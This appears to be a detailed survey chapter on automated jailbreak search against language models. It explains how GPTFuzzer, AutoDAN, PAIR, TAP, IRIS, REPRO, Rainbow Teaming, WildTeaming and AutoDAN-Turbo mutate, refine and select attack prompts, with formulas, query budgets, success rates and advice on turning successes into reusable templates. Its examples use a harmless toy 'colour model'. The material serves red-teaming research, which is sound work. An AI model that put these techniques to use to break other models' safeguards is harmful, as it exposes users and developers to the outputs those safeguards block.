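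In the 2023 study, the best template from a search with this tree succeeded on 60% of the questions against Llama 2 7B. The simple formula reached 55%, random choice 37%, and using each template in turn 29%. The 2024 study ran each experiment five times and found a similar gap of four percentage points between the tree and the simple formula, with a standard deviation of three points for the tree. Favouring templates with a good record clearly helps, but the evidence that the tree improves on the simple formula is weak.

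No single operator is essential. When Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time, the best template's success rate fell by two to six points.

### What GPTFuzzer found

The 2023 study used ChatGPT, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B as targets. The best human-written seed for each of ChatGPT and Vicuna already succeeded on 99 of 100 questions. Against Llama 2, the best seed succeeded on 20, and 47 of the 77 seeds failed on every question. After 50,000 queries, enough to try 500 new templates on all 100 questions, the best new template succeeded on 60% of the questions. At least one of the five best new templates succeeded on 87%.

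These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported results on the same questions the program used to pick the best templates. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Yu and colleagues searched against all three targets at once, then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions. At least one of the five worked on about 80% of the questions for Llama 2 70B, over 90% for Claude 2 and over 60% for GPT-4, although the search had used none of these models. Developers have since replaced all of them, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

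The researchers also asked ChatGPT to rewrite the best human template five times, without any feedback from the target. The rewrites did about as well as the human-written templates, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that feedback matters. But GPTFuzzer's five templates were the best of hundreds, so part of its advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from.

The 2024 study used 100 questions on which every seed template had failed. With up to 500 queries per question, Yu and colleagues found a working template for about 97 questions against GPT-3.5 and 90 against Llama 2, for five or six US cents per success. Mutation can therefore produce templates that work where none of the originals did. The templates transferred least well to Gemini, then a very recent model.

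Later fuzzers have kept much of this design. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) follows the same workflow with changes that make it more efficient. The TEMPLATEFUZZ attack by Shen and colleagues uses the family-tree selection rule to mutate chat templates.

### AutoDAN's genetic search

A genetic algorithm improves a whole population of candidates at once by combining the best ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, applied one to the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak. A language model first rewrites a human-written DAN prompt in many ways to create the starting population. The program then scores each version by how likely it makes the target to begin its reply with a chosen affirmative phrase. If the phrase consists of tokens r₁ to r_k, the score is

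S = Σ log P(r_j | prompt, r₁, …, r_(j−1)).

For the colour model, the phrase might be "The colour is". The score can rise while the target is still refusing. However, the program needs the target's token probabilities, which usually means running an open-weight model.

The highest-scoring prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The program chooses parents for the remaining places with probability proportional to e^S, and some parents swap sentences. A language model then rewords some of the results. The program also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and uses high-scoring words to replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The search stops when the target's reply no longer contains typical refusal words or when the program runs out of rounds.

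Liu and colleagues ran this search separately for each of 520 harmful requests. Against Llama 2 7B, the original DAN prompt succeeded on 2.3% of the requests, and the evolved prompts succeeded on 60.8%. This count treated any reply without typical refusal phrases as a success, so the researchers also asked a language model whether each reply answered the request. By that measure, the evolved prompts succeeded on 65.6%.

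The evolved prompts were less successful as reusable templates. When the researchers tried each one on the next 20 requests in the list, the success rate was 28.1% on Llama 2 and 81.0% on Vicuna. The Vicuna rate was 97.7% on the requests the prompts were evolved for. A tester who needs universal jailbreaks should therefore score each candidate on many requests during the search, as GPTFuzzer can.

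### Evolving formats that compress a conversation

Some jailbreaks spread a request over several messages. *M2S* (2025) compresses such a conversation into one prompt by inserting the user's messages into a fixed format. The three formats, all designed by hand, are a bulleted list, a numbered list and Python code. For the colour model, a tester could send a single numbered list of three questions that lead from a fruit to its ripeness to its appearance.

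*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to evolve new formats from these three. In each generation, the program tested the current formats and GPT-4.1 proposed new ones based on the scores. The program rejected any proposal without slots for the first and last messages, then kept the best formats. GPT-4.1 was also the first target and the judge, which scored replies from 0 to 1. In early runs, a score of 0.25 counted as a success, and the three original formats already succeeded 65% of the time. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.70 to leave more room for improvement.

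The search produced two new formats after five generations. The success rate over all 230 attempts on GPT-4.1 was 44.8%. The researchers then tested the five formats on five models, with 100 prompts per format and model. The table shows success rates per attempt.

| Format | GPT-4.1, first test | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list (seed) | 52.0% | 34.6% |
| Numbered list (seed) | 34.0% | 36.0% |
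| Python code (seed) | 52.0% | 35.8% |
| First evolved format | 47.5% | 36.6% |
| Second evolved format | 37.5% | 33.2% |

The averages are too close together to show that any format is better than another. The success rate also fell from about 50% in the first generation to 38% in the last. The search therefore found formats that work about as well as its seeds, with no sign of improvement. The new formats are forms with more elaborate instructions, and they still present the user's messages in order.

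None of the five formats succeeded on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is hard to interpret because some of the successes on other models may be ordinary help with harmless requests. Six of the twelve datasets that supplied the conversations come from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic, and the judge is instructed to check only whether the reply addresses the user's request. If some successes are of this kind, safety training alone would not explain why the formats never succeeded on two capable models.

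### How the seeds limit the search

These methods select templates only by how well they work, unlike Rainbow Teaming, which searches for many different tactics. Their mutants are therefore mostly new versions of ideas already in the seed list. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions or structures with the seeds and that the method struggles to find new kinds of attack. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that methods that refine handwritten templates with a few mutation operations depend heavily on the quality of those templates.

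GPTFuzzer's results show this dependence. Against Llama 2, every seed had failed on 46 questions. The search succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best seeds, with an average of 22 queries each. When it started from the 47 seeds that had never worked, it succeeded on only 21, and the average rose to 359. The choice of seeds mattered much less in the larger search for universal templates, where the best template succeeded on 57% of the questions with the good seeds and 53% with the failed ones. A failed seed can still contain a useful tactic, and with enough queries the search can make up for its poor wording.

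A budget can't so easily make up for a lack of seeds. Only one seed had failed on every question against Vicuna, and when Yu and colleagues started from that seed alone, the best template succeeded on only about 40% of questions. ChatGPT was a harder target for the original seeds, yet a search from its three failed seeds produced a template that succeeded on every question. This is only one comparison, but it fits how crossover works, since crossover needs at least two templates to combine.

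AutoDAN's success also depends on its starting text. In a simpler version of the search, Liu and colleagues replaced the DAN prompt with a plain instruction to answer every question. The success rate on Llama 2 was 27.3%, compared with 41.5% when the same version started from DAN, even though the DAN prompt barely worked by itself.

Templates descended from well-known seeds may also stop working at around the same time. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou et al., 2025) tested a fixed set of GPTFuzzer prompts on newer models. The prompts succeeded 5.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 50% on Qwen1.5 110B. The low rates may have occurred because some developers had trained their models to refuse these and similar templates. A new search against GPT-4o might have found prompts that succeeded more often.

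Diao and colleagues use no seeds. Their attacker receives a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and writes a harmful request from that person's point of view. A trained classifier predicts how many of six small models would comply, and the attacker rewrites requests with low predictions. The prompts with the highest predicted score succeeded 81.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 43.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were also more varied, scoring 0.83 on a measure of how much the prompts in a set differ in meaning, compared with 0.65 for GPTFuzzer and 0.50 for AutoDAN.

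AutoRed also changes what the prompts ask for, so this doesn't prove that working without seeds makes a better attack. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B whether the prompts might lead to unsafe answers, it flagged 99% of GPTFuzzer's prompts but only 16% of AutoRed's. AutoRed's requests may be better disguised or just less harmful. A fair test would give both methods the same list of behaviours.

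A tester who uses seeds should record the ancestry of every successful template. GPTFuzzer's family tree already contains most of this information, but a crossover has two parents, and the tester must note both. If 200 working templates all descend from two seeds, the search has probably found the same few weaknesses many times. The search will test a tactic missing from the seed list only if the mutating model happens to introduce it, so finding no failures is little evidence that the target can resist that tactic.

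## Refining an attack from the target's replies

Some methods, unlike GPTFuzzer, show each refusal to the attacker model, which then rewrites its prompt. Most of them work on one behaviour at a time, so a successful search produces a prompt that has worked for only that behaviour. The tester still has to turn the prompt into a template and find out where else it works.

### PAIR

The simplest of these methods is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker's instructions name the behaviour and one of three tactics: role-play, logical argument or a claim of authority. They also include a few example prompts, with notes on why each might work.

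In each round, the attacker assesses how to improve on its previous attempt and then writes a new prompt. The target receives only this prompt, with no record of earlier attempts. If the judge rates the attack unsuccessful, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again. Each such sequence of rounds is called a stream. By default, PAIR runs 30 streams of up to three rounds, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts per behaviour. It stops early if an attack succeeds.

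The study tested PAIR on the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, with the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker. PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours against Vicuna 13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but on no more than 4% against Llama 2 and two early Claude models. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4. The average against Claude Instant was 13.7, but it is based on only three successes.

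Feedback from the target contributed less than you would expect from PAIR's design. In streams of up to 12 rounds, most successes came from the first or second query, and the first query uses no feedback. Much of PAIR's strength therefore comes from trying many different openings. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck repeating itself and the success rate fell. The choice of tactic mattered more than feedback, with role-play alone producing 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

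All these targets and attackers are now old. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists PAIR's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 3%. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, PAIR reached 28% on the same target with the newer Gemma 3 27B as the attacker, although the budgets also differed. A low score for PAIR may therefore be due more to the attacker than to the method or the target.

### A four-round example

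Suppose PAIR tries to make the colour model name the colour of a ripe banana. The table shows an invented stream in which a judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counts as a success.

| Round | Prompt | Target's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks a paint shop clerk which tin matches a ripe banana | Apologises and offers advice on brushes | 1 |
| 2 | A greengrocer teaches a new assistant to recognise ripe bananas | Describes the smell and softness | 3 |
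| 3 | The greengrocer asks how the skin looks when the fruit is ready | Compares it to a lemon's | 6 |
| 4 | The greengrocer asks for the missing word on a ripeness chart | Writes "yellow" | 10 |

After the first refusal, the attacker drops the paint shop because it makes the request too obvious. The second reply shows that the target will discuss ripeness, so the attacker keeps the greengrocer and asks about appearance. The third reply identifies the colour without naming it, so the attacker only needs a format that requires the word itself.

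The search takes four queries to the target. PAIR's default settings would have ended this stream after the third round, before it succeeded. The default suits behaviours that a good opening prompt can elicit, and a tester who expects slow progress would do better to run fewer, longer streams.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

A single stream can follow a poor idea for several rounds. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extend PAIR so that the attacker explores several revisions of each prompt and continues only with the most promising. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps:

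1. The attacker writes b different revisions of every prompt still in the search.
2. An evaluator model removes revisions that no longer ask for the original information.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If more than w prompts remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores.

The search lasts at most d rounds. In the banana example, step 2 would remove a question about the fruit's shape, because the target would answer it without getting closer to naming a colour.

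The tester can work out the largest possible number of queries in advance. The search starts from one prompt, so round i begins with at most min(b^(i−1), w) prompts, and the total is

Σ b · min(b^(i−1), w), for i from 1 to d.

Mehrotra and colleagues use b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. The first round sends up to 4 prompts to the target, the second up to 16 and each later round up to 40. The total is at most 100 after four rounds and 340 after ten, while the simpler bound b × w × d gives 400. Each prompt also needs one call to the attacker and two to the evaluator, one before the target replies and one after, so a full search makes about four times as many model calls as target queries.

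In practice, most searches ended much earlier. The researchers ran TAP and PAIR on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an older list, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator.

| Target | TAP success rate | TAP average queries | PAIR success rate | PAIR average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
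| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

These rates are per behaviour. They are somewhat too high because the evaluator wrongly counted 13% of unsuccessful replies as jailbreaks, but TAP also beat PAIR when the researchers graded the replies by hand.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much two of the steps matter by removing them one at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times to make up for its smaller size. When they stopped removing off-topic prompts, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts waste queries and can fill all ten places in the next round, pushing out the on-topic prompts.

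The experiment didn't test the last step, which keeps the ten best prompts, so that step's effect on the success rate is unknown. Some limit is necessary, because a tree with four branches per prompt and no pruning would send more than a million prompts in its tenth round.

### IRIS

Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, present IRIS, a method that uses one model as both attacker and target. IRIS sends the model a harmful request and treats any reply of fewer than 20 words as a refusal. It then asks the model to explain why the request failed and, in a separate query, to modify it. The explanation is needed because a well-trained model tends to refuse if it is simply told to improve a failed attack.

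IRIS repeats this up to four times. Once the model gives a longer reply, IRIS asks it to rate the reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and rewrite it to score a 5. Each round uses three queries and the final step uses one, so IRIS makes at most 13 queries.

On the same 50 AdvBench requests, with a human grader, IRIS succeeded on 98% against GPT-4, with an average of 6.7 queries, and on 92% against GPT-4 Turbo, with an average of 5.3. These averages include the queries in which the model acts as the attacker, whereas the figures for PAIR and TAP count only queries to the target. IRIS also worked better on more capable models, with a success rate of 62% on Llama 3.1 8B and 94% on the 70B version. Ramesh and colleagues think the larger models are better at following the method's instructions.

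Much of the success comes from the final rewriting step. Without it, two full attempts at refining the prompt succeeded on only 68% of requests for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers used only the final step, giving GPT-4 a stock refusal to rate and rewrite, they succeeded on 58% of requests. A tester who saved only the refined prompt as a template would therefore lose much of the attack's effectiveness.

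### REPRO

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combines refinement with an evolutionary search like those of GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN. Its attacker is a compressed Mistral 7B, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The search starts with 24 prompts. After each generation, the program sorts the target's refusals into six types, such as ethical objections and changes of subject, and looks up tactics that might work against each type.

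To choose the next tactic, the program gives each one a weight:

0.4 · p(1 + c) + 0.4 · r + 0.2 · √(log N / n).

Here p is the tactic's estimated success rate, c is the average score of the prompts it has produced, and r measures how well it matches the analysis of the latest refusals. The last term works like the bonus in GPTFuzzer's formula, where n is the number of times the program has used this tactic and N is the total for all tactics. Tactics with higher weights are more likely to be chosen. The attacker then rewrites the best prompts with the chosen tactic, combines ideas from two or three of them, and criticises the results before the program sends any to the target. The three best prompts survive unchanged.

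REPRO succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests against each of 36 targets, the newest of which included Grok 4.1 and GPT-5-nano. The targets didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks. REPRO keeps searching until its own judge accepts a reply or it reaches a limit on generations, so the 100% isn't a success rate for a fixed budget. The same judge also determines the reported rate.

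Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded query counts for 211 searches, with a median of 24, a mean of 161 and a maximum of 5,589. The first population contained 24 prompts, so jailbreaks had succeeded for more than half of the behaviours before REPRO analysed any refusals. Up to eight of those first prompts could come from earlier successes on other behaviours, which made the later searches easier.

In a separate experiment, every search started without this help and could run for 100 generations. The full method succeeded on 100% of 50 JailbreakBench behaviours against GPT-4o mini and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing tactics at random reduced these rates to 88% and 90%, and removing the step that combines prompts reduced both to 90%. Without the analysis of refusals, the rates were 100% and 94%, and the drop from 98% to 94% could easily be chance. The researchers suggest, but haven't shown, that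 this analysis might help more in longer searches on behaviours that are hard to elicit.

PAIR and REPRO both found many of their successes before feedback could have helped, so a tester should compare any refining attacker with one that writes the same number of fresh prompts without seeing the replies. An attacker that starts from scratch on each behaviour loses what it learned on the last one. REPRO and AutoDAN-Turbo each keep a list of tactics between searches, while Red-TTT updates the attacker's parameters during the search.

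### What a conversation adds

PAIR and TAP send each prompt to the target in a new conversation. A multi-turn attacker continues the same conversation, so it can spread a request over several innocent-looking messages and build on what the target has already written. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker seven tactics and has it reason about the last reply before writing the next message. With ten conversations per behaviour, each up to five turns long, GOAT succeeded on 97% of JailbreakBench behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. X-Teaming, by Rahman and colleagues, first plans several scenarios with different characters and settings, and its successful attacks took about four turns. The target's refusals also stay in the conversation, which can make further refusals more likely. When *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026)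 let an attacker delete failed exchanges and continue from an earlier point, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65% to 76%. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method may do better because of better prompts or simply a larger search budget, which makes it harder to tell how much the conversation itself contributes. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trained one AI agent to manipulate another, the peak success rate was 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with a single, potentially longer message.

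### From one success to a template

A prompt from one of these searches usually has its request woven into the text. A tester can turn it into a template as follows:

1. Replace the request with a slot and remove details that suit only that request.
2. Put the original request back and run the prompt several times. The search may have stopped at a lucky reply, and the editing may have removed something essential.
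3. Fill the slot with behaviours that the search never used, including some from other subject areas. Send the same requests without the template, with the same number of tries, for comparison.
4. Repeat the test on other models.

The ripeness chart from the banana example shows why the third step needs varied behaviours. With a slot in place of "banana", the chart suits tomatoes and plums but makes little sense for post boxes. Suppose it works on nine of ten fruits and two of ten other objects. The overall success rate would be 55%, even though the template works reliably only for fruit. The tester could replace it with a general chart that has one missing entry, but this would remove the greengrocer's scene, which may be why the target answered.

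Prompts found for one request often do much worse on others, as AutoDAN's did on Llama 2. PAIR and TAP may have the same problem. Their transfer experiments did not test for it, because they tried finished prompts on other models without changing the request.

The alternative is to score each candidate on many behaviours from the start. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran REPRO this way on three models and found, for each model, a single prompt that succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests. It took 26 generations for Qwen3 8B, 89 for GPT-4o mini and 193 for Llama 3.1 8B. Testing 18 candidates on 50 requests takes 900 queries, and some searches lasted up to 17 hours. The researchers tested the final prompts on the same 50 requests they had used in the search, so they don't call the prompts universal, and it is not known how well the prompts work on new requests.

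### Transfer between models

Mehrotra and colleagues took the prompts that TAP had found on three models and sent them unchanged to other models. The table shows how many still worked.

| New target | Found on GPT-4 Turbo (42 prompts) | Found on GPT-4 (45 prompts) | Found on Vicuna 13B (49 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 69% | 41% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | – | 14% |
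| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 56% | 22% |
| Vicuna 13B | 79% | 64% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 74% | 62% | 55% |
| PaLM 2 | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the whole table, 62% of the transfers failed. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers graded each reply ten times and counted a success if any grade was positive. Jailbreak-Zero's prompts transferred much better, but Hu and colleagues measured this only between open-weight models.

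Prompts also transferred better from a resistant model to a weaker one than the reverse. Of the prompts found on GPT-4 Turbo, 79% worked on Vicuna, but only 33% of Vicuna's prompts worked on GPT-4 Turbo. PAIR's prompts showed a similar pattern, with 71% transferring from GPT-4 to Vicuna and 27% from Vicuna to GPT-4. A model that is hard to break is therefore a better stand-in for an expensive target. But part of the difference may come from the requests, since a search on a resistant model succeeds mostly on easy requests, which are also easier on other models.

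Prompts refined by one model can work less well on another, even a closely related one. Ramesh and colleagues found that IRIS succeeded on 98% of requests when GPT-4 refined its own prompts, but on 76% when GPT-4 received prompts refined by GPT-4 Turbo. Well-known templates can transfer even less well. In JailbreakBench results that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, a popular role-play template called AIM succeeded on 90% of behaviours against Vicuna and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

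When jailbreak prompts that work on one model fail on another, that is weak evidence that the second model is safe. None of the 136 prompts in Mehrotra and colleagues' test worked on Llama 2, but GPTFuzzer, which searched against Llama 2 directly, found a template that worked on most of the questions GPTFuzzer used.

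## Searching for many different tactics instead of one that works

GPTFuzzer, PAIR and similar methods select prompts only by how well they work, which is enough for a tester who just wants to show that a target can fail. But a developer who wants to fix the target needs to find as many of its weaknesses as possible, because training it to refuse one role-play template may not help against misspellings or false claims of authority.

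The usual success rate doesn't measure this. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces a measure that does. Let A_i be the share of behaviours for which an attack finds at least i different successful prompts in 30 attempts. Two prompts count as different if their similarity in meaning, as a language model measures it, is below 0.75. The score is

(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅) / 5.

On the new measure, an attack that finds exactly one successful prompt for every behaviour scores 20%. Against Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN, PAIR and the paper's own method, WildTeaming, all had ordinary success rates between 89% and 95%, but on the new measure AutoDAN scored 19.4%, PAIR 59.5% and WildTeaming 88.1%.

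Different prompts can share a tactic, so the researchers also counted the different tactics in each method's successful prompts. They found 55 for WildTeaming, 27 for PAIR and 36 for AutoDAN. AutoDAN's prompts were almost identical, but each probably combined many tactics, as DAN prompts tend to. A method can therefore have a high tactic count even if its prompts are repetitive.

### Rainbow Teaming's grid

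*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps the best prompt of each kind instead of the best prompts overall. It stores prompts in a grid, called an archive, whose rows are ten types of harm, such as fraud, and whose columns are ten tactics: slang, technical terms, role-play, claims of authority, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The researchers wrote both lists themselves, so they defined the space the program searches.

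The search adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, and repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a random prompt from the archive as the parent. It also picks a cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the cell's type of harm and then to fit its tactic.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
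4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. If the cell is empty, the new prompt goes in. Otherwise, a judge model compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful reply.

Suppose a tester uses a three-by-three grid against the colour model. The table shows how the target replied to the prompt in each cell.

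| | Role-play | Misspelling | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Names the colour | Refuses | (empty) |
| Street objects | Gives a hint | Refuses | Refuses |
| Weather | Refuses | Gives a hint | Refuses |

The program picks the greengrocer scene from the top left cell as the parent and chooses the cell for hypotheticals about street objects. The language model first turns the greengrocer into a postal worker who describes a post box to a new colleague. It then replaces this scene with a hypothetical question about how easy it would be to spot a post box in a heap of ripe tomatoes. The target replies that it would be very hard. The judge prefers this reply to the refusal that the cell's current prompt had drawn, so the new prompt replaces the current one, even though the target still hasn't named a colour. The greengrocer scene stays in its own cell.

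Next, the program writes a hypothetical about fruit. The target refuses, but the prompt goes into the archive because its cell was empty. All nine cells are now full, but only one contains a successful prompt. A tester should therefore report the share of cells with successful prompts, not the share of full cells.

Choosing the cell in advance makes the program try tactics that the language model would otherwise neglect. However, the program never checks that the new prompt uses the intended tactic, so a prompt in the misspelling column may succeed because of a role-play left over from its parent.

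The comparison in step 5 has an advantage over a numerical score. When the researchers used Llama Guard's score instead, many prompts soon reached the maximum and the archive almost stopped changing. According to Llama Guard, the resulting prompts did better than those found by comparison, but according to GPT-4 they did worse. The search had probably exploited Llama Guard's errors.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Without the check in step 3, the rate for Llama 2 rose to 99%, but the same prompts spread across many cells. The overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

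These rates are high partly because the search can choose an easy request within each type of harm. When Samvelyan and colleagues used the 100 fixed behaviours in JailbreakBench, 1,000 prompts broke Llama 2 7B on only 7 behaviours as scored by the benchmark's own judge, or 41 as scored by Llama Guard. PAIR, using the same attacker model and twice as many prompts, succeeded on 1 and 11 behaviours respectively.

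*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the rule of one prompt per cell, which discards a new idea if the cell already contains a slightly better prompt. A grid also doesn't guarantee varied successes. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), the most common words in the successful prompts from a grid search mostly related to one tactic, historical scenarios. The successes became more varied when the attacker also wrote from the point of view of invented people, such as a political strategist.

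### Mining tactics from real conversations

WildTeaming takes its tactics from people who use chatbots. The researchers started with two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and selected exchanges that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They sent the users' prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the ones that got harmful replies. This removed most of the plain harmful requests and left about 16,850 prompts.

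The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, separating each prompt's underlying request from the wording around it and describing every tactic it found, including any not on the list. This produced 105,438 descriptions, about six per prompt. The researchers grouped descriptions with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters. Some of the tactics were new to the research literature, such as opening with a content warning or hiding the harm in a joke.

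The number of clusters depends on the number of prompts and on how similar two definitions must be to count as one tactic. The researchers found only 510 clusters in a collection of DAN-style jailbreaks, but that collection had just 666 prompts, so it yielded about three clusters for every four prompts, compared with one for every three in the conversations. But new tactics become rarer as a collection grows, so only samples of equal size would show which source is more varied.

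To create an attack, the program picks a few random tactics and tells the attacker, Mixtral, to apply them to a harmful request. Two small classifiers then reject prompts that have become off-topic or harmless. These classifiers contribute little to the variety. On Vicuna 7B, WildTeaming scored 86.8% on the five-prompt measure with them and 83.4% without, while PAIR scored 56.1%, so most of WildTeaming's advantage comes from the supply of tactics. Against GPT-4, the advantage was smaller, at 60.1% to 44.9%.

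The users of these chatbots define the space, within limits set by GPT-4's descriptions and by the model that filtered the prompts.

### Learning which combinations to try

WildTeaming chooses its combinations at random, without using earlier results. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank Capital One, keeps WildTeaming's requests and tactics and adds a small neural network that learns which combinations tend to work. With 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, there are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, far too many to test.

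In each round, the program draws 500 random combinations. It represents every request and tactic as ten numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. From these, the network estimates each combination's chance of success, μ, and its own uncertainty, σ. The program then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution,

score ~ N(μ, σ²),

and gives the combination with the highest score to the attacker. The judge's verdict on the target's reply becomes new training data for the network. Because similar texts have similar numbers, one success also raises the estimates for combinations that the program has never tried. The program doesn't reuse a combination that has already succeeded.

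The random draw sometimes gives an uncertain combination a higher score than one with a higher μ. Suppose one combination has μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, and another has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3. The second gets the higher score about a quarter of the time. If both values of σ were ten times smaller, it almost never would. A single setting controls σ. The "subtle" version has a large σ and explores widely, while the "aggressive" version has a small σ and concentrates on what has already worked.

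Zymet and colleagues compared both versions with random combination over 10,000 attempts per target, using one tactic at a time. The table shows the success rate per attempt and how many different tactics succeeded.

| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2%, 2,293 tactics | 36.3%, 2,904 tactics | 56.7%, 4,068 tactics |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8%, 876 tactics | 15.5%, 1,414 tactics | 45.0%, 2,933 tactics |
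| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3%, 1,696 tactics | 24.7%, 2,136 tactics | 55.8%, 3,435 tactics |

The subtle version found more successes than random combination, and they were about as varied. The aggressive version found many more, but they were more alike. Against Llama 3 70B, its 4,500 successes came from 1,052 different requests, while random combination's 876 came from 864. Part of the aggressive version's higher success rate therefore comes from choosing requests that the target is more willing to answer, rather than from better jailbreaks.

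The tactic counts also overstate the variety, since WildTeaming's list repeats many tactics in different words. When the researchers grouped the subtle version's successful tactics against Llama 3 70B, they found nine families, including role-play and fictional framing. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that these groups match those already known from WildTeaming's data. The network finds known weaknesses faster, but it searches only the tactics on WildTeaming's list.

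In a second test, the requests were 400 fixed HarmBench behaviours, and the network could choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts per behaviour, it succeeded on 100% of behaviours against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The researchers don't report results for random combination under the same conditions. If every attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of success, 150 random attempts would almost always include at least one success, so this test provides little evidence about the value of learning.

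The network's training carries over to other models. After training on Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama 3 70B without further training. That is well below the 45.0% it reached after training on Llama 3 70B itself, but almost three times the rate of random combination.

### AutoDAN-Turbo's growing library

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts without any tactics and builds a library of them during the search. It defines a tactic as whatever a prompt adds that raises the judge's score. At first, the attacker can use any method to try to break the target, and the program records each prompt, reply and score. The program then takes pairs of attempts in which the second scored higher than the first. Another language model, the summariser, compares the two prompts and writes a name and a short definition for the tactic that might explain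 the improvement. The program also gives it the tactics already in the library so that it can avoid duplicates.

The program files each tactic under the reply the target gave before the improvement. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the tactics that helped last time. In the banana example, the target compared the skin to a lemon's, and the ripeness chart then raised the score from 6 to 10. The program would file "complete the chart" under the lemon reply, with a gain of 4 points. If the target later says a post box looks like a fire engine, the program can suggest the chart again.

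The attacker's next instruction depends on how much the retrieved tactics helped before:

- If the best one gained more than 5 points, the attacker uses it.
- If the best gained between 2 and 5 points, the attacker may combine several tactics with gains in that range.
- If none gained as much as 2 points, the attacker avoids them all and looks for something new.

The summariser's explanation is a guess, because the two prompts may differ in several ways and the program doesn't test the tactic separately before storing it. Later attempts provide a partial check, since a tactic that caused no improvement should help less when the attacker reuses it.

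The library reached 73 tactics with Gemma 7B as the attacker and 56 with Llama 3 70B. With the Llama attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench behaviours across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming. But with the Gemma attacker, it succeeded on 3.0% against Claude 2, compared with 2.0% for the plain requests. So a large library of tactics doesn't show that any of them work on a particular target.

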